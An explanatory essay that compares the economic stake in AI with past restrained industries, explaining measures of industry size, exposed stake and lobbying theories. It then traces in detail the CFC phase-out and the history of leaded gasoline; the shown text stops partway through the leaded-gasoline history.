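# The economic stake in AI compared with industries curbed in the past

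## What an economic stake is and how to compare stakes across decades

The economic stake in an industry is the money that people could lose if someone limits that industry. Owners can lose profits, workers their wages, lenders the money they lent, and customers the use of equipment that needs the product. Together, these losses are the incumbent stake. The limit, or restraint, may be binding or voluntary, and can range from a short delay or a cap on output to a full phase-out.

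People who think governments could restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) often point to industries that governments have curbed before. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can propellants that damage the ozone layer. They took lead out of gasoline, and from the 1970s they tightened the rules for the first generation of nuclear power plants. But investment in AI is far larger in dollars than anything those industries ever attracted, and ordinary politics may be unable to restrain an industry with that much to lose, which raises the question of whether the precedents still apply.

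Three modest stakes cannot show what happens when a stake is very large, so two bigger cases help here: British colonial slavery, which Parliament abolished in the 1830s while paying the slaveholders, and fossil fuels, which governments have so far limited only in part. The size of the stake cannot settle whether anyone ought to restrain AI.

### Five measures of one firm

At least five figures can be given as the "size" of an industry, and they can differ greatly even for the same firm. For example, an invented company called Alder makes a coolant for refrigerators and air conditioners.

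| Measure | What it counts | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | What customers pay in a year | $4 billion a year |
| Annual capital expenditure (capex) | Money spent in a year on long-lived assets such as plants, chips or data centers | $0.3 billion a year |
| Sunk capital | Past investment that the owner cannot get back by selling the asset or using it for something else | $2.5 billion |
| Market value | The price investors put on the whole company | $6 billion |
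| Assets of downstream users | Equipment and businesses of people who need the product but do not make it | $20 billion |

Alder's plants cost $3 billion to build, and the land and general-purpose tanks would sell for $0.5 billion, so $2.5 billion is sunk. The market value is higher than the cost of the plants because it includes profits that investors expect many years ahead. The $20 billion is the value of the 50 million machines that run on Alder's coolant, worth $400 each on average and all owned by other people.

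The largest figure is more than sixty times the smallest, so anyone can make Alder look big or small using only accurate numbers. Adding the figures together doesn't help, because market value already includes what the plants are worth to the company, and adding sunk capital would count them twice. Sales figures can also mislead, because young companies often publish a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. If sales are growing quickly, the run rate will be well above the revenue the company booked over the past twelve months.

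The most damaging mistake is to compare a flow with a stock. Sales and capex are flows, measured in dollars per year. Sunk capital, market value and users' equipment are stocks, measured as the total at a given date. Suppose Alder has an identical twin. Comparing Alder's capex of $0.3 billion with the twin's sunk capital of $2.5 billion would make the twin look about eight times as large. Comparing a year of data-center spending with everything that electric utilities had put into nuclear plants over two decades is the same mistake. A fair comparison sets capex against capex, or accumulated capital against accumulated capital.

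Even in a like-for-like comparison, the ranking of two industries can depend on the measure. A mature industry collects far more from its customers each year than it spends on new plants, while an industry in a building boom may spend more than it collects. The only remedy is to report several measures and see whether they agree.

### Dividing by the economy of the same year

A dollar bought more in 1975 than it does now, so people usually adjust for inflation with a price index when they compare sums across decades. This works well enough for a loaf of bread but not for an industry, because the economy has also grown in real terms. The same inflation-adjusted sum may have been a noticeable share of national output then and a small one now.

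In *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, Officer and Williamson use different measures to compare past sums, depending on what the money was for. They measure the importance to society of a large project, such as a canal, a war or a building, by its cost as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. They also use wealth as a share of GDP to measure what they call economic power, the ability to influence what the economy produces and how much. Their main example is the Empire State Building, which cost about $41 million in 1931. Adjusted for consumer prices, that was $606 million in 2011. The same share of GDP in 2011 would have been $8.09 billion, about thirteen times as much. They recommend the GDP-based figure for judging how important the building was compared with other projects of its day.

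The gap between price-adjusted and GDP-based figures widens with time and scale. MeasuringWorth's *Seven Ways to Compute the Relative Value of a U.S. Dollar Amount* puts the direct cost of the American Civil War at about $6.7 billion in 1860 dollars. Adjusted by a price index, that is $151 billion, less than a quarter of a modern US defense budget. Scaled to the same share of GDP, it is $28.35 trillion, more than 170 percent of a year's US output at the time of the calculation. Only the GDP-based figure indicates how large a burden the war was for the country.

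The method divides the stake, in the dollars of its own year, by that year's GDP in the same dollars. Inflation affects both numbers and cancels out. Suppose one industry sold $4 billion a year in an economy of $2 trillion, and decades later another sells $30 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion. The older industry's stake is larger, because its sales equaled 0.2 percent of GDP, against 0.1 percent for the newer one. This holds even if prices have tripled in between, which would put the older industry's sales at only $12 billion in today's money.

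Sales divided by GDP overstates an industry's share of output, because sales include what each firm paid its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds. A stock such as market value, divided by GDP, is strictly a length of time and not a share, because GDP is a flow. In an economy of $3 trillion, Alder's market value of $6 billion is 0.2 percent of GDP, or what that economy produces in about seventeen hours. The percentage is still useful for comparing one stock with another.

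In the short run, absolute dollars matter in politics, since a company with $100 million to spend on an election can buy the same advertisements whatever GDP is. But a larger economy also has more rival interests with more money, and over decades the price of influence probably rises with the wealth of the people bidding for it.

Which GDP to divide a stake by depends on who would impose the restraint and where the money is. For a decision by Congress about plants in the United States, the stake should be divided by US GDP. For a treaty that binds producers everywhere, the worldwide stake should be divided by world GDP. A worldwide total should not be divided by one country's GDP, because even the United States accounts for only about a quarter of world output, and the result would be inflated several times over. Market value is harder to handle because a company listed in New York may earn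 half its profits abroad, yet American officials deal with the whole company. Its market value divided by US GDP describes its weight in Washington, while the same value divided by world GDP describes its weight in a treaty negotiation. Where the two ratios give different impressions, it is best to show both.

### What a restriction would actually destroy

All five measures describe what exists before anyone restricts anything. They can badly overstate what a particular rule would cost, because some of the value survives. The part that a given restriction would destroy, after substitutes, resale and compensation, is the exposed stake. For a firm, it is a subtraction:

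**Exposed stake = present value of profits without the restriction − present value of profits with it**

Present value is what a stream of future profits is worth today. A dollar due in a year is worth less than a dollar in hand, so each year's profit is discounted at a rate *r* for every year of waiting. Present value is therefore profit in year 1 divided by (1 + *r*), plus profit in year 2 divided by (1 + *r*)², and so on. If the profit stays the same forever, the sum is the yearly profit divided by *r*.

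Alder earns $600 million a year after paying for new equipment. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those earnings are worth $6 billion, which is Alder's market value. The government then bans the coolant. Alder already holds the patents on a substitute, so it spends $400 million converting its plants and afterwards earns $570 million a year. Those earnings are worth $5.7 billion, or $5.3 billion after subtracting the cost of conversion, so Alder's exposed stake is $0.7 billion.

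Alder has a competitor, Birch, with a fifth of its sales. Birch earns $100 million a year, which makes it worth $1 billion. It has no substitute to sell, so under the ban it closes and sells its site for $100 million. Its loss is $0.9 billion, which is more than Alder's, so ranking the two firms by annual sales would put their stakes in the wrong order.

Small changes to the rule greatly affect these numbers. If the ban starts in ten years instead of now, Birch keeps a decade of profits, and the present value of its loss falls from $900 million to about $350 million. Any government compensation reduces the loss further. A company can even gain from the ban. Suppose that with Birch gone, Alder can charge more for the substitute and earns $660 million a year. Its future under the ban is then worth $6.2 billion, which is $0.2 billion more than before. The same subtraction gives the losses of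 workers and customers, with lost wages or lost use of equipment in place of profits. For the owners of those 50 million machines, the loss depends almost entirely on whether the rule lets them refill the machines they already have.

Something close to the negative case seems to have happened to American railroads. Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, studied the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which brought the railroads under a federal commission. Railroad share prices rose when the Act passed and fell in the 1890s when the courts cut back the commission's powers. Investors apparently thought the railroads were better off with the regulator. One reason this can happen is that producers may use regulation to reduce competition, according to Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization*.

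Prager's method is the most direct way to observe an exposed stake. If a share price reflects the present value of future profits, its fall on the news of a rule is investors' estimate of the subtraction above. But the news rarely arrives on a single day. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, tested the method on twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that it had surprisingly little power to detect their effects, because investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements. A flat share price on the day of a ban is therefore weak evidence that the ban costs nothing.

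The alternative is to model future profits both with and without the restriction. Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues did this for oil and gas production in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*. They define a stranded asset as the present value of lost future profits, which amounts to the formula above. According to the University of Massachusetts, they valued 43,439 production assets twice, once with the high demand that investors had expected and once with strict but plausible climate policies, and the difference may total $1.4 trillion. Any such estimate requires a forecast of profits without the restriction, and nobody will observe those profits if the restriction goes ahead. For an industry whose profits mostly lie in the future, that forecast accounts for nearly all of the estimated stake.

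### How a stake turns into political influence

Money at risk does not influence a legislature by itself. Two basic accounts explain how it comes to matter, and they point to different measures of the stake.

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it. Suppose a ban would cost four firms $200 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the firms would lose $800 million. But a firm that can lower the chance of the ban by ten percentage points with a $10 million campaign saves $20 million on average, so it will pay for the campaign alone if it has to. No citizen has more than $20 at stake or can noticeably change the odds, and each will get the $20 whether or not they helped, so most citizens do nothing while the firms organize.

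Olson argues that large groups do organize when someone can compel people to join or when members get a private benefit. The American Medical Association offered doctors journals and help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of these services. Businesses seldom need compulsion or private benefits to organize, because most industries contain few firms. Olson cites a congressional index of lobbying from the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 organizations represented business. He also cites a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members.

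If Olson is right, the size of the total stake matters less than how many people or companies share it. The owners of machines that run on Alder's coolant have $20 billion at stake in total but $400 each, and they will probably stay quiet unless a handful of refrigerator makers take up their cause. Olson also argued that an industry is strongest on narrow questions, where it is usually the only organized party. On issues that divide the whole country, it faces labor unions and other large organizations, and business as a whole is a large group with the usual trouble organizing. He noted that business had failed to stop social-welfare legislation and progressive taxes.

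The other account explains how business can deter reform without lobbying. Charles Lindblom's "The Market as Prison" (1982) starts from the fact that in a market society, business people decide how much to invest and whom to hire, and officials can only induce them, not command them. If a reform lowers expected profits, managers invest less, jobs disappear, and voters remove the officials rather than the executives. Officials know this, so they hesitate to pursue reform. Managers don't have to conspire or intend any pressure, since they are only looking after their own firms, and the prospect of a reform can be enough to hold back investment. Lindblom's example was a chemical plant in his own town that gave off a bad smell and irritated people's eyes. The town and state governments both hesitated to act because they feared the plant would move to another state.

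Political scientists call this structural dependence. It gives business a standing that other pressure groups lack. In The Spectator (1978), a reviewer of Lindblom's earlier book *Politics and Markets* wrote that it treats business people as public functionaries rather than as one more special interest. Lindblom wrote that the mechanism represses change without wholly stopping it, that companies often exaggerate the harm a rule will do and later live with it, and that governments can reduce the harm with tax benefits or loan guarantees.

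On Olson's account, the relevant figure is the exposed stake per firm. On Lindblom's, it is next year's capital spending and the jobs that go with it, because companies can withhold them. Owners of sunk capital have a strong reason to fight a restriction, but officials have less reason to fear losing it than losing new investment, since a finished plant cannot move and is worth running as long as it covers its operating costs. The threat to move is also weaker when the rule applies everywhere the company could go. Some restrictions also prompt new investment. The ban on Alder's coolant would push the company to spend $400 million on conversion, more than it normally invests in a year.

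## Chlorofluorocarbons: a small market with replacements in sight

In the mid-1980s the American chemical company Du Pont was in much the same position as Alder. It was the largest producer of a widely used coolant that governments were considering limiting, and it was better placed than its rivals to sell a replacement.

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They suited refrigerators because they neither burn nor poison people, whereas older refrigerants such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide were dangerous when they leaked. Manufacturers also used CFCs to propel hairspray, make plastic foam and clean circuit boards. In the mid-1970s Du Pont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Most of the rest belonged to other large chemical companies, including Allied-Signal in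 the United States, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. UNEP's *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade*, prepared for a United Nations workshop in 1986, reports that only 21 companies supplied the industry's production statistics, which probably covered more than 80 percent of world output of the two most common types, CFC-11 and CFC-12. The firms organized easily, as Olson would have expected of so small a group.

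### What producers sold and what users owned

Du Pont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, roughly a quarter of world supply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, published in March 1988. The newspaper's *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the whole market at $2.7 billion a year, which is fairly consistent because it would make Du Pont's share 22 percent. The Greenpeace paper *Du Pont* quotes Joseph Glas, who ran the company's CFC division, as putting worldwide sales at $3 billion, which would make its share 20 percent.

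Production volume gives a rougher check on the $2.7 billion sales figure. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the world produced more than 2 billion pounds a year, which implies an average price of at most $1.35 a pound. CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold for less than $1 a pound wholesale, so either the other types cost much more or the market was somewhat smaller than $2.7 billion, but it was not several times larger. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of Du Pont's total sales, which were around $30 billion a year at the time, so the company could easily have survived losing the entire business.

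The industries that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had far more at stake than the companies that made them. Kendall, Bevington and Crayston (1978) measured sales and employment in both groups for the European Commission, in *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons*. The European Community's ten producers sold about $220 million of CFCs a year, at the study's exchange rate, and directly employed about 2,300 people. The aerosol industry, which bought two-thirds of the CFCs sold within the Community, had retail and export sales of about $2.6 billion and employed about 43,000 people.

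A Du Pont spokesman arguing against regulation claimed in 1975 that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people. A figure like that includes businesses that could carry on with another chemical. The economic stake also included equipment already in use. *The High Cost of Cool* (Lieberman, 1994), a study for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, valued the air-conditioning and refrigeration equipment in American homes and businesses at about $135 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs* counted 160 million refrigerators in homes and 5 million in businesses, air conditioners in over 140 million vehicles, and 80,000 cooling systems in large buildings.

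The limits put very little of that $135 billion at risk, because they applied to the production of new CFCs. Owners could keep running their machines and refill them from existing or recycled supplies. The refrigerant was also a small part of the price of a new refrigerator, so even a replacement that cost several times as much would add little to the total. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), published alongside the agency's first limits on CFC production, put the cost to American society through 2000 at between $1.1 billion and $2.9 billion, depending on how quickly a few user industries adapted. This was roughly 1 to 2 percent of the value of the equipment, although at the time the law required only a cut in CFC use, not yet a ban.

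### From the first warning to the phase-out pledge

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs destroy ozone. CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

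Du Pont and other companies put $3–5 million into research on the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. Du Pont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it ran a well-financed publicity campaign defending CFCs.

Companies that used CFCs began to abandon them before the federal government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFC propellants. Other consumer companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of Du Pont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, legislators in a dozen states introduced bills, and a federal ban on most aerosol uses took effect in 1978. World sales of CFC-12 for aerosols halved between 1976 and 1983, from about 237,000 metric tons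 to 118,000, according to the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) table *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002).

European governments rejected the American approach, so European producers kept most of their aerosol business. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the US ban and were left with more plants than they needed. Du Pont had learned that a rule in only one country could hurt it while its foreign competitors carried on as before.

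In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the limits on CFCs to other uses, and Du Pont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The threat of regulation faded mostly without the lobby's help. Public interest had declined once CFC spray cans were gone, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4 percent, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in the rules. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* reports that Du Pont had spent some $70 million on replacement chemicals in the late 1970s. The company now stopped this work because every candidate was too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs while CFCs remained legal.

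In 1985 British scientists reported that far more ozone was disappearing over Antarctica each spring than anyone had predicted. Scientists disagreed about the cause of this "ozone hole," but it alarmed the public in a way that forecasts of gradual decline had not. Demand for CFCs was also growing again, as sales for cooling and foam made up for lost aerosol sales. In June 1986 two Du Pont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the standard atmospheric models with higher production figures and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They advised holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Du Pont waited for its customers to take a position first, and announced its support for international limits after the Alliance endorsed them that September.

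On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required a freeze on CFC use at 1986 levels from mid-1989, a 20 percent cut from 1993 and a 50 percent cut from 1998. The EPA had wanted to phase out CFCs completely within ten years, while Du Pont preferred twenty or thirty. The company supported the weaker treaty once American officials assured it that the terms would not favor its European competitors.

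Du Pont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote back in early March 1988 to three senators who had reminded the company of its old promise. He said the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On March 15 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the populated northern latitudes. On March 24 Du Pont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs. It set no date but hoped to have replacement refrigerants within five years.

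Governments then tightened the treaty in London in June 1990, agreeing to end CFC production by 2000 and to set up a fund to help developing countries switch. By 1991 Du Pont executives were encouraging the EPA to move faster, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. Du Pont planned to stop production a year earlier, but the Clinton administration, worried about shortages, persuaded it to continue.

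### Why Du Pont changed its position

Du Pont attributed its decision to the science. Heckert said that the company had refused to act on speculation but did not hesitate once it had hard evidence. Another executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Glas gave a similar account in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. The timing of the 1988 pledge supports these accounts, since Du Pont reversed itself within days of the panel's report.

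The dates fit less well for 1986. Du Pont endorsed international limits a year before aircraft measurements linked chlorine to the ozone hole. Its own modeling that summer provided some evidence, but only as a forecast, and Du Pont had spent a decade calling such forecasts too uncertain to act on. The 1986 change also matters more than the 1988 pledge, because it broke the industry's united opposition while the treaty was still being negotiated. An ICI executive called the 1988 pledge anything but a major shift, since it was already clear that these CFCs would eventually disappear.

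Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from Du Pont officials, found that excess capacity had kept the price of CFCs flat in real terms for more than a decade and that Du Pont had to give its large customers heavy discounts. The company expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much. They were also hard to make, and each needed hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so only a few large firms could compete. But customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were available, so this market could exist only if governments created it. If customers bought just 40 percent of the old volume at five times the old price, revenue would double. Profit would not necessarily rise, because production costs would also increase, but the example shows why a producer might welcome losing most of its volume.

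A limit could also make money for producers before any replacement was ready, because scarcity would raise the price of what they were still allowed to sell. EPA estimated that higher prices would transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from American consumers through 2000, and under a quota system the money would go to CFC producers. The top of that range is more than twice the highest estimate of the cost to society over the same period. EPA also warned that producers might delay the replacements to keep collecting this money. Du Pont may therefore have stood to gain from a limit, which would make its exposed stake negative, as Alder's was in the version where its competitor closed.

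Profit alone does not explain why Du Pont changed its mind in 1986, though. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, yet the company dropped its work on replacements in the early 1980s instead of asking for a ban. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, said that chemical companies supported the treaty because their CFC patents had run out and the new compounds would be more profitable. Du Pont officials denied that patents influenced them. The lack of patent protection helps to explain the thin profits, but not the timing of Du Pont's change.

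The threat of American regulation fits the dates better. By 1986 EPA officials were saying in public that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and the head of the Alliance both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. If they were right, Du Pont could no longer carry on as before and had to choose between a slow treaty that bound its competitors and a fast American rule that did not. It had already experienced a domestic rule with the aerosol ban. The treaty would have been the better option even if the replacements brought in no extra money.

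The explanations are partly compatible. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. The ozone hole made regulation likely, and Du Pont could tolerate or even profit from it by selling replacements. It is harder to judge how much the promise of profit mattered, because their evidence on replacement profits consists mostly of what Du Pont expected. The actual results were mixed. Congress taxed CFCs to recover some of the windfall and restricted several of the replacements, and the electronics industry, which had been Du Pont's most profitable remaining CFC customer, largely stopped buying this kind of chemical.

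Falkner puts more weight on divisions within business, and his evidence comes mainly from the years after 1987. He uses trade-press reports of research budgets, product plans and the choices of user industries to explain how a treaty that halved CFC use became one that ended it. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Once the treaty was in place, the producers competed to replace their own product, and Du Pont's research spending on alternatives rose from over $30 million in 1988 to over $45 million in 1989. The producers also disagreed about which replacements to favour. Du Pont and Atochem expanded production of HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and also developed HFCs, which contain no chlorine. ICI moved more decisively into HFCs. Most European governments soon called for tighter limits on HCFCs than the United States wanted.

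Companies that used CFCs were just as divided. Aerosol makers could switch easily, while refrigerator makers mostly waited for their chemical suppliers to find a replacement. Some large companies moved early. The Los Angeles Times' *4 Major Firms Agree to Cut or End Release of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* reported that Nissan would stop using CFCs in its air conditioners by 1993 and that AT&T would halve its use by 1991. Falkner argues that companies had "technological power" because governments never seriously considered developing replacements themselves and had to rely on industry to learn what was feasible. So many firms had something to gain from going first that this power sped up the phase-out, when it could have slowed it.

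His account explains the tightening of the treaty better than it explains Du Pont's decision in 1986, before the producers split. But it helps explain why there was never a united defense of CFCs, despite the $135 billion worth of equipment at stake. CFC users had different alternatives, and Maxwell and Briscoe add that the cost of switching was spread thinly among them.

### Forecasts of the cost and what happened

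Three estimates of the cost to the United States illustrate how much depends on what an estimate includes.

| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1988 | Limits like those of the original Montreal Protocol | Through 2075 | $21 billion (present value, 1985 dollars) |
| EPA, as the Los Angeles Times reported in 1994 | Eliminating CFCs | Through 2075 | $45 billion |
| Lieberman for CEI, 1994 | Effect of the phase-out on refrigeration and air conditioning only | 1994–2003 | $44.5–99.4 billion |

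In 1988 the EPA compared its $21 billion cost estimate with benefits of $3,575 billion, nearly all from avoided skin cancer deaths, valued at $3 million each. It discounted the future at only 2 percent a year, which favors benefits that arrive late. At 6 percent, the value of the avoided cancer deaths was still about twelve times the costs. The later EPA estimate put costs at $45 billion and benefits at $32 trillion. The benefits depend heavily on how much ozone would have disappeared over a century without controls, which nobody can observe. But even if these estimates overstated the benefits tenfold, the benefits would still exceed the costs many times over.

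Lieberman estimated a higher cost over a much shorter period. The largest item, $28–42 billion, was for vehicle air conditioners. He assumed that 140 million vehicles would each need two more services, each costing $100–150 more than before. Much of the increase came from the price of the refrigerant, which production limits and a federal tax had raised from under $1 a pound to $8–10 wholesale. Motorists paid that money, but a large part of it went to the Treasury and to whoever owned the remaining CFCs. The EPA's 1988 analysis excluded such transfers because they move money between people without using up resources. Its figure is therefore a better estimate of the loss to the country, though Lieberman's is a better guide to how angry consumers might become.

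Lieberman's upper figure also includes $32.1 billion for extra electricity, on the assumption that the new refrigerants would be less efficient. But the cooling systems of large buildings became more efficient. By 2000 owners had converted or replaced 45 percent of them, and the newer equipment was saving almost 7 billion kilowatt-hours and $480 million a year, according to the EPA web page *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*. Lieberman had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that new machines were more efficient because they were better engineered, and that new machines running on CFCs might have done better still. He may be right, but nobody built such machines to compare. To get these savings, owners also had to pay for new equipment, sometimes years earlier than they otherwise would have.

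Replacements arrived at about the speed the industry had predicted. In 1988 Du Pont and Allied-Signal expected safety testing to take at least five years, with no guarantee that any compound would pass. Du Pont had just found that a promising solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals. By the 1994 model year most new cars used an HFC. The electronics industry did better than planned by learning to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to make boards that needed no cleaning. Rocketdyne, an aerospace company, cleaned its metal parts with a vibration technique borrowed from denture cleaners.

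Some people did lose money. A mechanic in Los Angeles told the Los Angeles Times in 1994 that he had to charge more than $100 for a refill that had recently cost $40, and that business was "way off." High prices also encouraged smuggling. But the industries that had depended on CFCs kept going without them. *Fluorocarbon Industry Contributes $158 Billion To U.S. Economy* (2013), from the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, an industry group, put annual US sales of fluorocarbons and related goods and services at $158 billion in 2013.

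## Leaded gasoline: a concentrated industry that lost its allies

Du Pont, whose support helped bring about the limits on CFCs, also sold the lead additive used in American gasoline, but it had no replacement to sell. The main substitute was further refining of the oil, so the business would go to the refiners, who were Du Pont's customers.

### What lead did in an engine

A gasoline engine compresses fuel and air before the spark plug ignites them. Higher compression gets more work from each gallon, but too much makes some of the fuel ignite early. This wastes power and makes a sound called knock. A fuel's octane rating measures its resistance to knock. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline prevented knock by slowing combustion. The finished additive also contained chemicals that combined with the lead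 and carried it out through the exhaust to keep it from building up in the engine.

Refiners could raise octane without lead, mainly by catalytic reforming, which rearranges the molecules in gasoline. But reforming uses more crude oil per gallon of gasoline. Lead was nearly always cheaper, and its advantage grew as crude prices rose in the 1970s, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of Ethyl Corporation, et al* (1983), the record of a competition case against the additive makers.

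Removing lead would cost three groups money. Makers of the lead additive would lose their product. Refiners would need more equipment and more crude oil, though they could expect to pass some of the cost on to drivers. Carmakers had designed engines for high-octane fuel but did not care where the octane came from.

The carmaker GM and the oil company Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the lead additive. The chemical company Du Pont manufactured the additive and controlled GM. That October, workers at a Standard plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and die of lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. Kovarik (2005) uses company papers to show that GM and Standard were studying alcohol and benzene as alternatives while telling the US Public Health Service that there were none. In January 1926 a committee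 of medical experts found "no good grounds" for a ban. The committee had only a few months and relied partly on an Ethyl laboratory test. Within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

The lead additive had been on sale for less than three years, so little money depended on it yet. It probably mattered more that its owners dominated both cars and fuel, and that almost nobody else was researching it.

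### What the additive makers had to lose

By the 1970s four companies made all the lead additive sold in the United States, apart from small amounts that Ethyl and Du Pont imported from their own Canadian plants. No new firm had entered since 1964. The commission's final order in the competition case applied only to Ethyl and Du Pont. An appeals court threw out the order in 1984 because of its legal reasoning, but did not object to the sales figures.

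| Company | Total sales, 1977 | Lead additive sales, 1977 | Approximate minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl | $1.2 billion | over $200 million | 17% |
| Du Pont | $9.4 billion | over $200 million | 2% |
| PPG Industries | $2.5 billion | over $75 million | 3% |
| Nalco Chemical | $445 million | over $75 million | 17% |

The four companies together sold at least $550 million of lead additive that year, a little under 0.03 percent of US GDP. Ethyl and Nalco depended heavily on these sales, while the additive was a sideline for Du Pont and PPG.

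Ethyl Corporation's *1967 Annual Report* (1968) gives sales of nearly $469 million and earnings of $29.7 million, but those totals include paper, plastics and aluminum, which the company had entered through acquisitions. Petroleum chemicals, mostly lead additives, accounted for $199.3 million of the sales. The report gives no separate profit figure for them.

In 1972, lead additives made up 34 percent of Ethyl's $631.6 million in sales, or about $215 million. Ethyl Corporation (1973) told its shareholders that the additives' share of operating profit was substantially higher. Chemicals, including lead additives, brought in $94 million of the company's $122 million operating profit. The additives therefore earned well above $41 million, which would be 34 percent of operating profit, and presumably less than $94 million. Ethyl earned about 29 cents of operating profit per dollar of chemical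 sales, compared with 9 cents on everything else.

The Federal Trade Commission found the same pattern at the other firms. Between 1974 and 1979, Du Pont's annual return on its additive business ranged from 1.7 to 7 times the company average. Nalco earned a pre-tax profit of roughly 20 percent on its additive sales. An internal Ethyl document from early 1975 called the business a "golden goose."

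The makers could charge so much because the lead additive was a tiny part of the price of gasoline. In the early 1970s an average gallon contained about 2.25 grams of lead. The additive was about 40 percent lead by weight, so a gallon needed 5.6 grams of it. At the 1978 price of about 73 cents a pound, that amount cost nine-tenths of a cent. Ethyl calculated that a 10 percent price rise would cut its sales volume by only 4 percent. Revenue would rise by 5.6 percent (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056), while the cost of raw materials would fall.

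The high returns came from old plants whose cost the companies had mostly written off. Du Pont gave the commission a study estimating that a new plant would have returned only 2 to 6 percent a year. The judge distrusted the study because it assumed an outdated process and counted only the first year of operation. Still, none of the four companies was likely to build another American plant for a shrinking market. A restriction would take away large profits but not much recent investment.

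These accounts also rule out Kovarik's account of the industry's early profits. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who led the GM research, estimated that leaded gasoline could take a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Kovarik writes that profits were ten times as high within a decade and had reached the billions by the 1950s. But Ethyl's petroleum chemicals had sales of only $183 million in 1965, and through the 1950s Ethyl shared the American market only with Du Pont. American refiners bought roughly a billion pounds of additive in 1974, which would have cost them about $730 million even at the much higher 1978 price. In 1962 GM and Standard Oil sold all of Ethyl for about $200 million, far too little for a company earning billions.

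Kovarik may have applied Midgley's figure of 3 cents a gallon to later gasoline use. By the 1950s Americans were burning well over 33 billion gallons a year, and 3 cents on 33 billion gallons is $1 billion. But the additive cost less than one cent per gallon of gasoline, so its makers could not have earned 3 cents. Their profits might add up to billions, but over several decades rather than annually.

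### How the carmakers changed sides

Albemarle Paper, a much smaller company from Virginia, bought Ethyl in 1962, which ended Ethyl's ties to both GM and Standard Oil. There was no federal lead rule for the sellers to escape, but the sale left GM free to turn against lead without damaging a company it owned.

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 gave carmakers a reason to abandon leaded gasoline. The amendments required deep cuts in the hydrocarbons and other gases in car exhaust, and carmakers responded with the catalytic converter, a canister in which a thin coating of precious metal helps burn off pollutants left by the engine. Lead coats the metal and ruins it, so most new cars from the 1975 model year on needed unleaded gasoline. The EPA required refiners to offer at least one unleaded grade from July 1974.

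Ethyl Corporation had tried to prevent this. In the 1960s it was developing devices to catch lead particles in the exhaust, and it built an emissions laboratory in Detroit. By early 1973 it had more or less given up on keeping new cars on leaded fuel. It complained that motorists would have to accept unleaded fuel and "inefficient low-compression engines" as long as carmakers insisted on converters.

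From then on, the additive makers were defending a market that would shrink as people scrapped their older cars. The EPA's other lead rule, issued in November 1973 to protect health, threatened to shrink it faster. It limited the average amount of lead across all the gasoline a refiner sold, and the limit was to fall in five steps to half a gram per gallon in January 1979.

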